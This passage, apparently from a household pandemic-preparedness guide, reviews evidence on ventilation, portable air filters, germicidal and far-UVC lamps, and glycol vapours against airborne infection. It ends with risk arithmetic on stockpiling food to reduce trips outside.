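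A carbon dioxide monitor also can't show whether a filter is working, because filters remove particles but not the gas. A crowded living room with a good filter may read 1,800 ppm and still have fairly clean air. The reading doesn't depend on whether anyone is infectious, either. With a patient alone in a bedroom that gets 45 m³ of fresh air an hour, the monitor would read only about 830 ppm. Most guides treat that as good ventilation, even though a visitor might inhale an infectious dose in an hour. The monitor is most useful for comparing rooms or finding out how far a window has to be open to make a difference.

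### Outbreaks in poorly ventilated buildings

Evidence for ventilation comes from a tuberculosis outbreak at a university in Taipei. *Effect of ventilation improvement during a tuberculosis outbreak in underventilated university buildings* (Du et al., 2020) covers 27 cases and 1,665 contacts. Carbon dioxide in the buildings had peaked at about 3,200 ppm, which by the formula above means roughly 6.5 m³ of fresh air per person per hour. Engineers brought the peak down to about 600 ppm, which implies about 16 times as much fresh air. None of the new contacts at the university developed tuberculosis afterwards, over an average follow-up of almost six years.

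Du and colleagues estimated that the improved ventilation cut tuberculosis among contacts by 97 per cent (confidence interval 50 to 99.9 per cent). They adjusted for health workers' efforts to trace contacts and treat hidden infections, but those efforts happened during the same outbreak, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the ventilation. The study had no comparison building, and outbreaks often fade by themselves. Tuberculosis also spreads almost entirely through the air, usually over many hours of shared classes, so ventilation should matter less for a virus that people can catch in one conversation.

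*Increasing ventilation reduces SARS-CoV-2 airborne transmission in schools* (Buonanno and colleagues, 2022) compared 10,441 classrooms in Italy's Marche region, 316 of which had mechanical ventilation. The risk of COVID-19 infection was at least 74 per cent lower in classrooms with mechanical ventilation than in those that relied on windows, and at least 80 per cent lower where the system supplied more than 10 litres of air a second for each student.

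That is a large benefit, but the ventilation systems were not assigned at random, and schools that had them may also have had newer buildings, smaller classes or better-off families. The researchers did not know how often teachers in the other classrooms opened the windows, and many pupils would have caught the virus at home. Only 3 per cent of classrooms had mechanical ventilation, so the estimate for the best-ventilated ones is based on few infections.

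An older study avoided some of these problems because the army decided where people slept. *Building-associated risk of febrile acute respiratory diseases in Army trainees* (Brundage et al., 1988) compared recruits in modern barracks, sealed to save energy, with recruits in old, leaky ones. Over 47 months, the rate of feverish respiratory illness was about 50 per cent higher in the modern barracks. The barracks may have differed in other ways, such as how many recruits shared a room, but the recruits were alike in age, training and daily routine. Of the three studies, this one probably gives the best estimate of how fresh air affects ordinary respiratory infections, and it found a much smaller effect than the other two.

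### Fewer particles and less virus

Researchers know far more about how well filters clean air than about whether they prevent illness. *Many studies of air-cleaning tech say they curb viral spread*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, describes a review of 672 studies of ventilation, filtration and disinfection. Ninety per cent examined only environmental samples, such as air. Only 8 per cent included human participants, and six were randomised trials.

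Brierley and colleagues cite a manufacturer's test in which a portable air filter cleared more than 99 per cent of virus particles from a room-sized chamber in 20 minutes. Reductions in occupied rooms are smaller. School Air's *Research & Evidence*, a list of studies in favour of classroom filters, describes a trial in 95 Milan classrooms in which filters cut fine particles by 32 per cent. But much of the fine dust in a city classroom drifts in from outside all day, so that figure is a poor guide to how well filters remove virus that pupils breathe out.

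Conway Morris and colleagues (2022), in *The removal of airborne SARS-CoV-2 and other microbial bioaerosols by air filtration*, tested the air of a COVID-19 ward in Cambridge for the virus itself. They found it on all five days before they switched on a machine that combined a HEPA filter with ultraviolet light, on none of the five days while the machine ran, and on four of the five days after they switched it off. Because the virus returned, its disappearance is unlikely to have been a coincidence. But they studied only one ward for three weeks and did not test whether fewer people caught the disease.

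*Portable air cleaners and residential exposure to SARS-CoV-2 aerosols* (Myers et al., 2022) reports a similar experiment in the homes of people with COVID-19. Each patient isolated in a room with a purifier for two days, one with the HEPA filter in place and one without. The researchers found virus in the air of 7 of 16 rooms without the filter and 4 of 16 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The purifier ran on its lowest setting to limit noise but still delivered about 450 m³/h. This is the closest evidence there is to a family's situation, and it suggests only weakly that filtration reduces airborne virus.

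The largest study of virus in air, *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*, had less encouraging results. It used air samples from an American asthma trial in which researchers had randomly given each classroom four working purifiers or four with the filters removed. A hidden sound generator made the two kinds indistinguishable. The four working purifiers delivered a total of 720 m³/h, or 3.6 air changes an hour in a classroom of 200 m³.

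CIDRAP's *HEPA purifiers not tied to less viral exposure in elementary classrooms* reports that, among 200 classrooms, those with real filters had a slightly smaller variety of viruses but no less exposure to virus overall. Mass General Brigham's *HEPA purifiers alone may not be enough in schools* reports an average of three different respiratory viruses per classroom, and as many as 13 in some. Children in a full classroom keep adding virus to the air, often close to a sampler or to each other. The amount of virus in a busy room therefore may not fall in proportion to a filter's rated output.

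### The English care-home trial

In July 2026, Hay and colleagues published AFRI-c, the largest trial yet of whether portable filters prevent infections, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. According to the University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes*, the trial covered 91 care homes and 1,158 older residents between 2021 and 2024, with each home taking part for one winter. The researchers randomly assigned 47 homes to receive filters, up to five for shared areas and one for each of up to 16 bedrooms. The other 44 homes carried on as usual.

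The filters made no clear difference to respiratory infections, antibiotic prescriptions, hospital admissions or staff sickness. Prasad, a physician who had long doubted the case for filters, quotes the main result in the commentary *A cluster randomized trial of HEPA*. Residents with a bedroom filter averaged 0.99 respiratory infections over the winter, compared with 1.04 for similar residents in the other homes. The adjusted ratio was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.33. This result is compatible with a reduction of a fifth, or with none, but a reduction of much more than a third is unlikely.

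Critics question whether the filters were running. Staff were supposed to leave them on day and night from September to May, or about 6,500 hours per filter. The university describes compliance as high, but Joseph Allen, a Harvard specialist in exposure to air pollution, said in CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* that it was unclear how often the homes had used them.

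Rees, Kipping and colleagues measured compliance in two ways, and both results were above 96 per cent. The first measure was lenient, requiring a resident's filters to be on at only 20 per cent of checks, and the second was the percentage of days on which the filters were in use. A larger weakness is that staff did the checks themselves, once a day, which shows little about the other 23 hours or the fan speed. The protocol called for an energy meter on each machine and weekly readings, but the compliance figures come from the staff's reports.

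Interviews suggest that lapses in filter use were common enough that homes had to manage them. Staff told Rees, Brierley and colleagues that cleaners had put machines into sleep mode by wiping the touchscreen, and that residents changed the settings by brushing past. One man with dementia kept turning off the filter beside him to save electricity. Homes put up large signs to stop people from unplugging the filters.

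Even if every filter had run perfectly, the airflow would have been modest. The researchers chose low settings so that residents would tolerate the noise and draughts, with sleep mode in bedrooms and a planned minimum of 160 m³/h in each shared area. In a 150 m³ lounge, that adds about one air change an hour. If ventilation, settling and decay already provided the equivalent of 1.5 air changes an hour, filtration would cut the dose from the shared air by about 40 per cent. If half the residents' exposure came that way and the rest from close contact with staff and other residents, their total dose would fall by about 20 per cent. An effect of that size is well within the trial's confidence interval.

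The bedroom filters probably helped less. Each resident slept alone, so most of the time nobody else was in the room to infect them or catch an infection from them. A filter could protect a resident from a carer coughing across the room, but not from one leaning over to help them dress.

The trial's count of infections was also imprecise. A single new symptom, such as sneezing, a red eye or a cough, counted as an episode, so the total must have included some allergies and irritations that removing virus from the air would not prevent. Most staff who described their methods took symptoms from care records or handovers instead of asking each resident, so they could have missed mild illness. Rees, Kipping and colleagues suggest that the daily filter checks may have prompted staff in the filter homes to look at residents more closely, which would make the filters seem less effective. Brierley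 and colleagues had decided against using fake filters because blowing unfiltered air around might spread infection.

Nobody measured the air, so the trial cannot show whether the filters failed to clean it or cleaned it while residents caught infections in other ways, as the University of Bristol acknowledges. Ruth Kipping, one of the researchers, recommends that care homes not buy portable filters to prevent infections, which is reasonable advice for filters used as they were in the trial. A faster filter beside a patient at home may still help, but the result should lower confidence that filters prevent many infections when people share meals, carers and surfaces.

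### Trials in other care homes and nurseries

An Australian trial, *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care*, used much stronger filtration. Machines in residents' bedrooms supplied at least eight air changes an hour, or three in sleep mode. Half had a HEPA-14 filter and half had none but were otherwise identical, and the groups swapped after three months. The participants' average age was 85, according to AJMC (2024), a health-care news outlet. Scimex's *HEPA-14 air filters may not slow the spread of infections* reports no clear difference in infections overall, but fewer infections with the filter among people who completed the study.

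That second finding is unreliable. *Air Filters for Infection*, an essay by a researcher at the health charity 1Day Sooner, gives an odds ratio of 0.53 (0.28 to 1.00) for the 104 of 135 people who finished the study. Most of those who left had died. In the first three months, eight people who had caught a respiratory infection died, and six of them had a real filter. Leaving out these eight people removes infections mainly from the filter group, which makes the filter look better. But the trial recorded only 73 infections, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers also put no filters in dining rooms and lounges, where residents met.

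Day-care centres in Finland produced the best results. *Air cleaning reduces incident infections in day care* reports that portable filters raised the flow of clean air to between 2.1 and 2.9 times what the ventilation supplied. Children's infections fell by 18 per cent (2 to 31 per cent), from 0.95 to 0.78 a month. In *The effect of room air cleaners on infection control in day care*, parents missed an average of 3.77 days of work over about six months because of a sick child, compared with 5.53 at other centres.

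The weakness is that, according to School Air, only two centres had filters. They had about 43 children, while the comparison group had 607. A bad cold that happened to miss those two centres could produce the same result. If the 18 per cent figure is right, it also suggests a limit to what filters can do. Multiplying the clean air by 2.1 to 2.9 should cut the dose from well-mixed air by roughly 50 to 65 per cent, so most of the children's infections probably came from playing face to face, sharing toys or living with siblings.

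Reviews of the older literature reached similar conclusions. The Conversation's *Study uncovers no compelling evidence* (2023) describes a review that found no good evidence that air treatment reduces illness and slightly more evidence for ventilation. Brierley and colleagues say the review covered 32 studies. Another 2023 review found a benefit from HEPA filters, but *Air Filters for Infection* traces it to a single study of a fungal disease among hospital patients with weakened immunity. People catch that disease from spores in the building's air rather than from each other, so filters are unusually well suited to preventing it.

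Together, the trials suggest that running filters in busy shared buildings prevents between none and about a fifth of respiratory infections. Better evidence may come from a randomised trial in schools, set out in *Classroom air purifiers for reducing school absence* (2025). No trial appears to have counted infections in households.

### Where a filter does most at home

*Air Filters for Infection* argues that filters prevent fewer infections than hoped because most infections happen at close range, within seconds, while a filter takes minutes to clear a room. The earlier sickroom example had the same problem when the carer leaned over the patient. The essay's best counter-argument is that a few people emit far more virus than others. When researchers deliberately infected 36 volunteers with COVID-19, two of them produced 86 per cent of the live virus detected. Someone like that can fill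 a whole room with virus, which gives a filter much more to remove.

A filter is therefore most useful where people share air for hours without being face to face. Suppose a patient stays in the 30 m³ bedroom from the earlier example, where each cubic metre of air contains one quantum, and 10 m³ of that air leaks into the rest of the flat every hour. The rest of the flat has a volume of 100 m³ and a removal rate of 1.5 per hour. A flatmate who never enters the bedroom and breathes 10 m³ of air over 20 hours at home inhales about 0.67 quanta and has a 49 per cent chance of infection.

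A filter that delivers 300 m³/h lowers that chance to about 20 per cent if it stands in the living room and about 8 per cent if it stands in the patient's bedroom. The bedroom is better because the filter cleans the air before it spreads through the flat, which also helps anyone who has to go in. A household with only one filter should put it in the sickroom and keep the door shut. A second filter can go wherever the others spend most of their time.

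Much the same applies to visitors who sit a few metres away. The filter should keep running after they leave, because at five air changes an hour it takes about 36 minutes to clear 95 per cent of the pathogen from a room. A filter does little for people talking across a small table. They would do better to meet outdoors or wear respirators.

### Weather, smoke, power cuts and neighbours

Open windows work best when it is windy or much warmer or colder outside than inside. On a still, mild day, one open window may change the air very slowly. Opening windows on opposite sides of the home or putting a fan in the window helps.

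A window fan in a sickroom should blow outwards, so that replacement air flows in from the rest of the home and less of the patient's air leaks into the hallway. (A positive-pressure room does the reverse and keeps contaminated air out.) Other windows should be open a little, because a strong fan in a closed-up home can pull exhaust gases back down the flue of a boiler or fireplace. A carbon monoxide alarm is essential in any home that burns fuel.

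Wildfire smoke can make it harmful to open windows for days. Filters can then do most of the air cleaning because they remove both smoke and virus, but smoke wears them out quickly. It also weakens the electric charge that helps many MERV-13 filters catch small particles. Households in fire-prone areas need spare filters and should still let in some fresh air when the smoke thins.

Filters stop working in a power cut. A filter that draws 50 watts uses 1.2 kilowatt-hours a day, so a one-kilowatt-hour portable battery would run it for less than a day. It makes sense to save the battery for the hours when someone is in the room with the patient and rely on open windows and closed doors the rest of the time.

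People in flats may also share air with their neighbours. In 2003, SARS infected more than 300 residents of Amoy Gardens, a Hong Kong housing estate. Investigators concluded that bathroom fans had probably drawn contaminated droplets out of the drains through floor traps that had dried up. Pouring water into rarely used drains refills the traps and costs nothing. Sealant around pipes and a draught strip on the front door cost little and can reduce the air that leaks in from other flats. In homes where one heating or cooling system recirculates air between rooms, closing and covering the vents in the sickroom keeps the system from spreading the patient's air. This is suitable only if the room has another source of heat and the equipment can cope with the reduced airflow.

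## Germicidal light and disinfectant vapours

A filter cleans only the air that its fan pulls through it, so cleaning faster means more noise or more machines. Ultraviolet light can silently disinfect much of a room's air at once. It leaves microbes floating but unable to infect anyone. In some laboratory tests, ultraviolet light disinfected air far faster than a filter could, but trials that counted infections have had mixed results.

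### How dose determines survival

Germicidal lamps emit UVC, ultraviolet light with a shorter wavelength than the rays that cause sunburn. Conventional lamps contain mercury vapour and emit mainly at 254 nanometres. A microbe's DNA or RNA absorbs this light, and the damage stops the microbe from multiplying. Newer krypton-chloride lamps emit far-UVC, at about 222 nanometres, which proteins absorb strongly. *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) describes evidence that a virus's proteins pass the absorbed energy on to its RNA. Proteins in the outer layers of the skin and eye protect people by absorbing most of the light before it reaches living cells deeper down, but a virus is too small to be shielded in this way.

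The dose is the intensity of the light multiplied by the time a microbe spends in it. An intensity of one microwatt per square centimetre (µW/cm²) delivers one millijoule per square centimetre (mJ/cm²) in 1,000 seconds. In the simplest model,

surviving fraction = e^(−k × dose)

where k measures how susceptible the microbe is. In a small laboratory chamber, Buonanno and colleagues measured a k of 20.1 for an influenza virus and 2.36 for a mouse norovirus. They had earlier found 12.4 for a human coronavirus. Inactivating 90 per cent of each took 0.11, 0.98 and 0.19 mJ/cm² respectively. The last few per cent take longer than the formula predicts, because some particles resist the light. About 8.5 per cent of the norovirus had a k of only 0.35.

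Light inactivates a constant proportion of the remaining microbes each second, so its effect converts directly into eACH:

added eACH = 3.6 × k × average intensity in µW/cm²

At an average irradiance of 1 µW/cm², the measured values of k give about 72 eACH for the influenza virus, 45 for the coronavirus and 8.5 for the norovirus. A lamp's rate depends on the virus, unlike a filter's, so a household buying a lamp for an unknown pathogen is less certain how well it will work.

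### Upper-room lamps, enclosed units and far-UVC

Upper-room fixtures shine 254-nanometre light across the space above people's heads, and louvres keep the light off the people below. The light disinfects only the air near the ceiling, so that air must keep mixing with the air people breathe. According to slides by the tuberculosis specialist Edward Nardell for the US Department of Energy (2022), body heat, movement, vents and fans usually mix the air enough.

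Enclosed units keep the lamp inside a box or an air duct. They are safer to be near, but they share the main limitation of filters, which is that they treat only the air a fan moves through them. *Inactivation of Pathogens in Air Using Ultraviolet Direct Irradiation Below Exposure Limits* gives typical rates of 1 to 5 eACH for conventional systems, compared with up to about 20 to 40 for upper-room lamps.

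Far-UVC lamps shine directly into the occupied part of a room, so they depend less on air mixing and can work under a low ceiling, but they also expose everyone in the room to the light all the time.

### Measles in schools

William Wells, after whom the Wells–Riley model is named, began fitting upper-room lamps in schools in and around Philadelphia in 1937. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13 per cent of susceptible children in classrooms with lamps caught it, compared with about 54 per cent in those without. The difference is large, although the classrooms were not assigned at random.

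Later trials did not repeat this success. In the 1940s, researchers tested lamps in rural schools in New York State, where many pupils travelled by bus, and found no comparable protection. A British trial in Southall, west London, found little effect on illness. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) reports the usual explanation that children infected each other in places without lamps, such as school buses.

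The arithmetic supports that explanation. Suppose a susceptible child would inhale 3 quanta during an epidemic, enough for a 95 per cent chance of infection, and lamps remove 90 per cent of the pathogen from classroom air. If all the exposure happens in class, the dose falls to 0.3 and the risk to 26 per cent. If only a third of the exposure happens in class, the dose falls to 2.1 and the risk is still 88 per cent. A trial in the second case would probably fail to show a benefit, even though the lamps work equally well in both.

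However, the same explanation could excuse almost any negative result, and those trials did not measure where each child caught measles. Lerner and colleagues conclude that lamps in schools have significantly reduced measles, mumps and chickenpox, which is a generous reading of mixed results. They also cite a recent analysis of historical data that found a third to a half fewer absences for respiratory illness in schools with lamps, except in summer.

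### Guinea pigs on hospital roofs

The best evidence that upper-room light prevents infection comes from experiments in which the treated air was the only likely source of infection. Escombe, Moore and colleagues (2009), in *Upper-Room Ultraviolet Light and Negative Air Ionization to Prevent Tuberculosis Transmission*, piped air from a Lima ward of patients with both HIV and tuberculosis to guinea pigs on the roof. Guinea pigs catch tuberculosis very easily.

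The experiment ran for 535 days. On alternate days, staff turned on the ward's ultraviolet lamps and sent the air to one group of about 150 animals. On the other days, they left the lamps off and sent the air to a different group. Over the study, 106 of 304 animals in the untreated group became infected (35 per cent), compared with 29 of 307 in the ultraviolet group (9.5 per cent). After adjusting for differences in airflow, Escombe and colleagues estimated that the lamps prevented 70 per cent of infections. The ward already had 5.9 air changes an hour, and achieving a similar cut in dose through ventilation alone would have taken roughly 14 more.

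These lamps worked at a median humidity of 77 per cent, although some laboratory studies had suggested that damp air weakens the effect of ultraviolet light. Small fans beside the lamps mixed the air during the day, so the result applies to lamps used where the air is well mixed.

A later experiment in South Africa used a similar design on a ward for drug-resistant tuberculosis and found a reduction of about 80 per cent. Lerner and colleagues give the lamps' contribution as 24 eACH. Studies in two countries have therefore found that upper-room lamps can make shared air much less infectious. But the guinea pigs were never close to patients, on the ward or elsewhere, so the experiments provide little evidence of how many infections the lamps would prevent among people who are.

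### Care-home trials

People in care homes meet in many places, which makes them harder to protect. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, July 2025) reports a randomised trial in four homes in South Australia. The researchers divided each home into two zones and fitted ultraviolet units, including fan-driven purifiers, in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms. The units ran in one zone for six weeks and stayed off in the other. After a two-week gap, the zones swapped. The researchers ran this cycle seven times over 110 weeks.

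There were 227 respiratory infections with the units on and 248 with them off. The adjusted ratio was 0.91 (confidence interval 0.77 to 1.09), close to the 0.92 in the English trial of bedroom and lounge filters.

After the trial had begun to run longer than planned, the researchers added an analysis that fitted a trend to the weekly infections and gave a statistically significant reduction of 12.2 per cent. This result deserves less weight than the main one because it draws on the same infections. If the lamps had no effect and each infection were independent, chance would commonly produce a gap of about 22 between the two totals. The actual gap was 21, and outbreaks make chance differences larger.

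The trial was a weak test of what disinfected air can do. Residents' bedrooms had no units, and residents and staff moved freely between zones, so someone could catch a virus in an untreated zone and fall ill in a treated one. The researchers designed the study to detect a halving of infections, and pandemic restrictions prevented them from sampling the air. The result makes a very large benefit from this kind of installation unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the units disinfected the air poorly or people caught their infections elsewhere.

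Veeva's *Far UVC light devices in long term care facilities to reduce infections* describes a far-UVC trial in three Nova Scotia care homes that randomly assigned groups of 18 to 36 residents to working lamps or identical-looking placebo lights in their common areas. The placebo improves on the Australian design, in which staff knew when the units were on. AI Analytics' *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly* lists the trial as having finished in May 2025 with 550 participants, but no results appear to be public. Nor do there appear to be public results from a French trial of ultraviolet devices in nursing homes, which planned to enrol 1,200 people and finish in June 2026, according to DecenTrialz's *Efficacy of Ultraviolet Germicidal Irradiation Devices to Reduce Respiratory Infections*.

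CHAIR's *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026), an announcement by a Canadian infection-control coalition, describes planned hospital pilots of a fan-assisted upper-room device. The announcement cites a reduction of up to 99.7 per cent in airborne pathogens. The pilots are meant to show whether patients catch fewer respiratory viruses.

### Far-UVC tests in whole rooms

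The highest disinfection rates come from far-UVC. Lerner and colleagues describe a test in a room-sized chamber with a steady supply of airborne *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria. Lamps within the stricter international exposure limit added 35 eACH. At a higher intensity, within the current American limit for skin, they added 184, close to the roughly 200 that RAND's plan would require if workers wore respirators without fit testing. No practical number of portable filters could supply that much in a large workplace.

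Buonanno and colleagues then tested far-UVC in a working room at Columbia University where staff clean mouse cages. Dirty bedding releases mouse norovirus, which is harmless to people, so they could measure a real airborne virus without adding one. They ran four ceiling lamps in alternate weeks for four months. Infectious virus in the air samples fell by 99.8 per cent (98.2 to 99.9 per cent), or 412-fold.

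The ventilation already supplied 36 air changes an hour. In a well-mixed room, a 412-fold reduction would mean that the lamps added about 14,800 eACH. Buonanno and colleagues reject that figure because the room's air mixes poorly, and a rough correction for this gives 1,480 or 2,960. Even the lower figure is hard to believe, because given the norovirus's measured susceptibility, it would require an average intensity of about 170 µW/cm², far above anything the researchers measured in the room. They suggest that tests in the small laboratory chamber may underestimate how susceptible airborne viruses are, or that irregular airflow gave some of the virus a larger dose. The experiment is good evidence that far-UVC greatly reduced live virus at the sampling point, but its eACH figures are a poor basis for planning home use.

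Like filters, far-UVC gives less protection at close range. If breath takes five seconds to travel across a table from one person to another, far-UVC at 184 eACH would inactivate only about 23 per cent of the pathogen on the way. The same lamps would cut the steady level in a well-mixed room with a removal rate of 1.5 per hour by more than 99 per cent. A lamp that performs very well in a chamber could therefore do little in a trial.

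*If far UV is so great, why isn't it everywhere* notes that the benefit of treating one building is spread thinly and hard to detect because people move between buildings. A convincing trial would need a closed community, or lamps in many of the places its participants visit.

### Exposure limits for skin and eyes

Safety bodies set ultraviolet limits as a total dose over an eight-hour day. The table uses figures from Lerner and colleagues and adds the steady intensity that would reach each limit in eight hours.

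| Light | Limit | Dose (mJ/cm²) | Intensity for eight hours (µW/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 254 nm | International | 6 | 0.2 |
| 222 nm | International | 23 | 0.8 |
| 222 nm | American, eyes | 160 | 5.6 |
| 222 nm | American, skin | 480 | 16.7 |

The American body raised its far-UVC limits in 2022, so a lamp can comply with them and still deliver several times the dose that the international limits allow. Both sets of limits are set for an eight-hour working day, so a lamp that shines on a patient for 24 hours would have to run at a third of the intensity to stay within the same daily dose.

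Too much 254-nanometre light causes painful eyes and reddened skin, usually hours later. Most people recover within days. In one extreme case, nurses who worked for an hour close to an exposed lamp had symptoms for up to two years. The cancer risk from properly installed lamps appears very small. The International Commission on Illumination estimated that someone exposed to the full limit every working day for 20 years would raise their risk of non-melanoma skin cancer by 0.37 per cent.

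Far-UVC causes far less immediate harm, but researchers know less about the effects of decades of exposure. Lerner and colleagues found only one long-term human study, which followed six eye doctors for a year. The doctors had no ill effects, but they averaged only 6.7 hours of exposure a week, at doses around the old, lower exposure limits. Hairless mice that received 400 mJ/cm² a day, five days a week, for 66 weeks showed no obvious skin abnormalities. Other experiments have found minor skin damage in mice and signs of DNA damage in human retinal cells grown in a dish. These uncertainties matter more for someone who sleeps under a lamp every night than for someone who turns it on during a deadly outbreak.

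### Ozone and other pollutants

Far-UVC converts some of the oxygen in air into ozone. Ozone irritates the lungs and reacts with fragrances and citrus-scented cleaning products to form fine particles. Upper-room lamps can cause similar reactions when ozone enters from outdoors.

Buonanno and colleagues found no rise in ozone or particles in the mouse room, but they did not expect one because the room had 36 air changes an hour. Many homes have less than one air change an hour. For upper-room lamps, Lerner and colleagues recommend removing particles at the equivalent of at least 3 air changes an hour and keeping out or filtering ozone. They also recommend ventilation or filters wherever far-UVC is used. Activated carbon removes ozone, but an ordinary particle filter doesn't.

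A 75 m³ living room needs a filter that delivers 225 m³ of clean air an hour to reach 3 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH). A household would therefore have good reason to buy a filter first, even if lamps were free. Far-UVC light also fades and weakens some plastics and fabrics, and can harm houseplants.

### Installation, maintenance and unproven products

Upper-room lamps need ceilings higher than about 2.4 metres, and preferably above 2.7 metres, which rules out many homes. A shiny ceiling can reflect light down onto people, and anyone on a ladder or a top bunk may be in the beam. An installer should measure the light at head height. Researchers in Lima kept the light to 0.4 µW/cm² at 1.8 metres, had patients and staff wear exposure meters, and cleaned the bulbs every two months. They received no complaints.

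Few buildings get that much care. In *Healthcare Workers' Perception of Measures to Reduce the Risk of New Tuberculosis*, one health worker reported that lamps became useless because maintenance could take more than five years. People can't see UVC, so they can't tell from a lamp's faint glow whether it emits too little to work or enough to be dangerous.

In 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that some handheld ultraviolet wands sold to consumers could injure skin or eyes within seconds. A lamp sold as far-UVC needs a filter to block the small amounts of more harmful wavelengths that krypton-chloride bulbs emit. Buyers should look for independent measurements of the lamp's spectrum and output, and for electrical safety certification.

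Martonicz (2026), in *Whole-Room Microbial Reduction Devices*, similarly advises hospital buyers to check a device's regulatory status instead of trusting the vendor's presentation. Such checks matter for ionisers, which charge particles so that they stick to surfaces, because all 24 commercial models that Escombe and colleagues tested performed poorly. A large prototype prevented an estimated 60 per cent of tuberculosis infections in their guinea pigs, but its users had to clean it carefully. Dust from one cleaning probably caused an outbreak in the cages below.

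### A lamp or a filter

Far-UVC has become much cheaper. Lerner and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of $10,000 to $20,000 a year to cover about 93 m² of floor. In *Contra Binder on far UVC and filtration*, Kaufman (2026) prices one lamp, the Aerolamp, at $500. It draws about 10 watts, so a one-kilowatt-hour battery could run it for around four days in a power cut. The lamp lacked the safety certification of an ordinary consumer product, but its makers were working on a cheaper, certified version.

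Kaufman used software to model the lamp in a 75 m³ room and got a median of 11.6 eACH across 25 bacteria and viruses. He assumed that its output would fall to 70 per cent over 11,000 hours, which is five years at six hours a day or 15 months of continuous use. Over those hours, the lamp would supply an average of 9.8 eACH at a total cost of $53 per eACH. The cheapest filter also cost $53 per eACH at full speed, but Kaufman found that speed too loud for conversation. He estimated that running the filter at half speed would double its cost per eACH.

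The lamp's effect varies a hundredfold between microbes, from 0.44 eACH for the least susceptible to 44 for the most. With a removal rate of 1.5 per hour from other sources, the lamp would cut the dose 8.7-fold for the median microbe but only 1.3-fold for the least susceptible. A filter supplying 5 eACH would cut it 4.3-fold for both.

A filter suits an ordinary bedroom better than a lamp does. In the earlier sickroom example, a filter delivering 300 m³ an hour reduced the carer's risk from 95 to 32 per cent. Adding a lamp that supplied 12 eACH would cut the risk to 17 per cent, but the lamp might supply much less against an unfamiliar pathogen. Adding a second filter of the same size instead would cut it to 19 per cent and also remove smoke and dust. A lamp makes more sense as a later addition, for people who have adequate filtration and can't tolerate more noise. Lerner and colleagues also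 put filters first for low-ceilinged rooms where people spend many hours.

Lamps compete better with filters in large rooms, because the light travels further before it hits a wall. In a hall of 600 m³, eight times the volume of the first room, Kaufman's model gave 2.2 eACH. That is about a fifth of the figure for the first room, whereas the increase in volume alone would have cut it to an eighth. He put the five-year cost per eACH at $230 for the lamp and $848 for the cheapest filter at half speed. The lamp's figure appears to leave out its gradual fading. Including that would raise the cost to about $270, which is still much cheaper than the filter.

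Homemade filters compare better with far-UVC for a group buying only for an emergency, because most of their five-year cost is electricity and replacement panels. One Corsi–Rosenthal box would supply about 2 eACH in the same hall, and two boxes run at half speed would cost far less to buy than one lamp. Far-UVC may be the better investment for a church or dance hall that wants cleaner air every week.

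### Glycol vapours

Some researchers propose filling the air of large buildings with a thin vapour of triethylene glycol, a liquid that theatres use to make fog. The vapour is usually invisible at low concentrations. The leading idea, which Lerner and colleagues describe as dehydration, is that it condenses on airborne droplets and draws water out of the microbes inside. It could therefore act on many pathogens throughout a room, including in the air between two people.

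The idea of disinfecting air with glycol vapour dates from the 1940s, when laboratory tests showed that glycols rapidly inactivated influenza virus and several bacteria. Trials in hospitals and barracks found fewer airborne microbes in some cases but no clear effect on infections. Interest faded, partly because the machines of the time could not hold the vapour at a steady level. In newer chamber tests with MS2, a virus that infects only bacteria, the vapour had the same effect as 12.3 to 28.5 air changes an hour without ventilation and 8.6 to 16.5 with it. These rates are well above what most building ventilation supplies, but MS2 is only a stand-in for human viruses, and nobody has shown that the vapour prevents infections in a modern building.

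The US Environmental Protection Agency rates triethylene glycol as having very low toxicity, and during COVID-19 it allowed emergency use of one product in certain indoor spaces. Rats and monkeys that breathed air saturated with the vapour for 12 to 18 months showed no harm. However, studies of people who work around theatrical fog have linked heavy exposure to irritated airways, and old glycol fluid can release other irritating chemicals. Those studies involved thicker fogs and mixtures of glycols, so they may overstate the danger of a thin vapour. They also don't show how months of exposure would affect children or people with asthma.

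Advocates see the vapour mainly as an emergency measure because industry already makes triethylene glycol in bulk and a building needs little equipment to use it. Lerner and colleagues put the cost of a dispenser for about 930 m² of floor at roughly $1,000. They rank the method first for arenas, where lamps and portable filters are impractical. The unanswered safety questions would also matter less during a deadly outbreak than in normal times.

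Households should not improvise with glycol vapour. Some glycols, including the ethylene glycol in antifreeze, are poisonous, and a fog machine can easily produce far more vapour than the tests used. In a bedroom, a filter can match the air-cleaning rates from those tests without adding anything to the air.

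## Staying home: food, medicine and separation from the sick

People who stay at home share less air with others. This helps against any pathogen that spreads from person to person, as long as nobody in the home is already infected.

While shops are open and taps run, as they mostly did during COVID-19, stored food and medicine save trips to places where people might catch the disease. For this, a household needs weeks or months of food but no stored water. If shops, water or power fail, it needs stored water, light and food that people can eat cold, usually for days rather than months.

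### How much risk a full cupboard removes

Suppose each shopping trip carries a 0.5 per cent chance of infection (an illustrative figure) and a household has to stay home for 20 weeks. Shopping twice a week would mean 40 trips and a total risk of 18 per cent, while one large shop every four weeks would mean five trips and a total risk of 2.5 per cent.

A respirator that cut the dose tenfold on all 40 trips would lower the risk to about 2 per cent, so a household with well-fitting respirators gains much less from storing a lot of food. Deliveries left on the doorstep also save trips, as long as drivers keep working.

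Going out to work can add more risk than shopping. If one adult also spends 100 days in a workplace at the same 0.5 per cent daily risk, the total risk is 50 per cent with frequent shopping and 41 per cent with monthly shopping. Stored food therefore helps most in households whose members can all stop going out. A family with four weeks of food gets the most protection by saving it for the weeks when infection is most common nearby.

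### What limits the time at home

A household can stay home only until it runs out of an essential. A family with three months of rice but 30 days of heart medicine has to get more from a pharmacy within a month.

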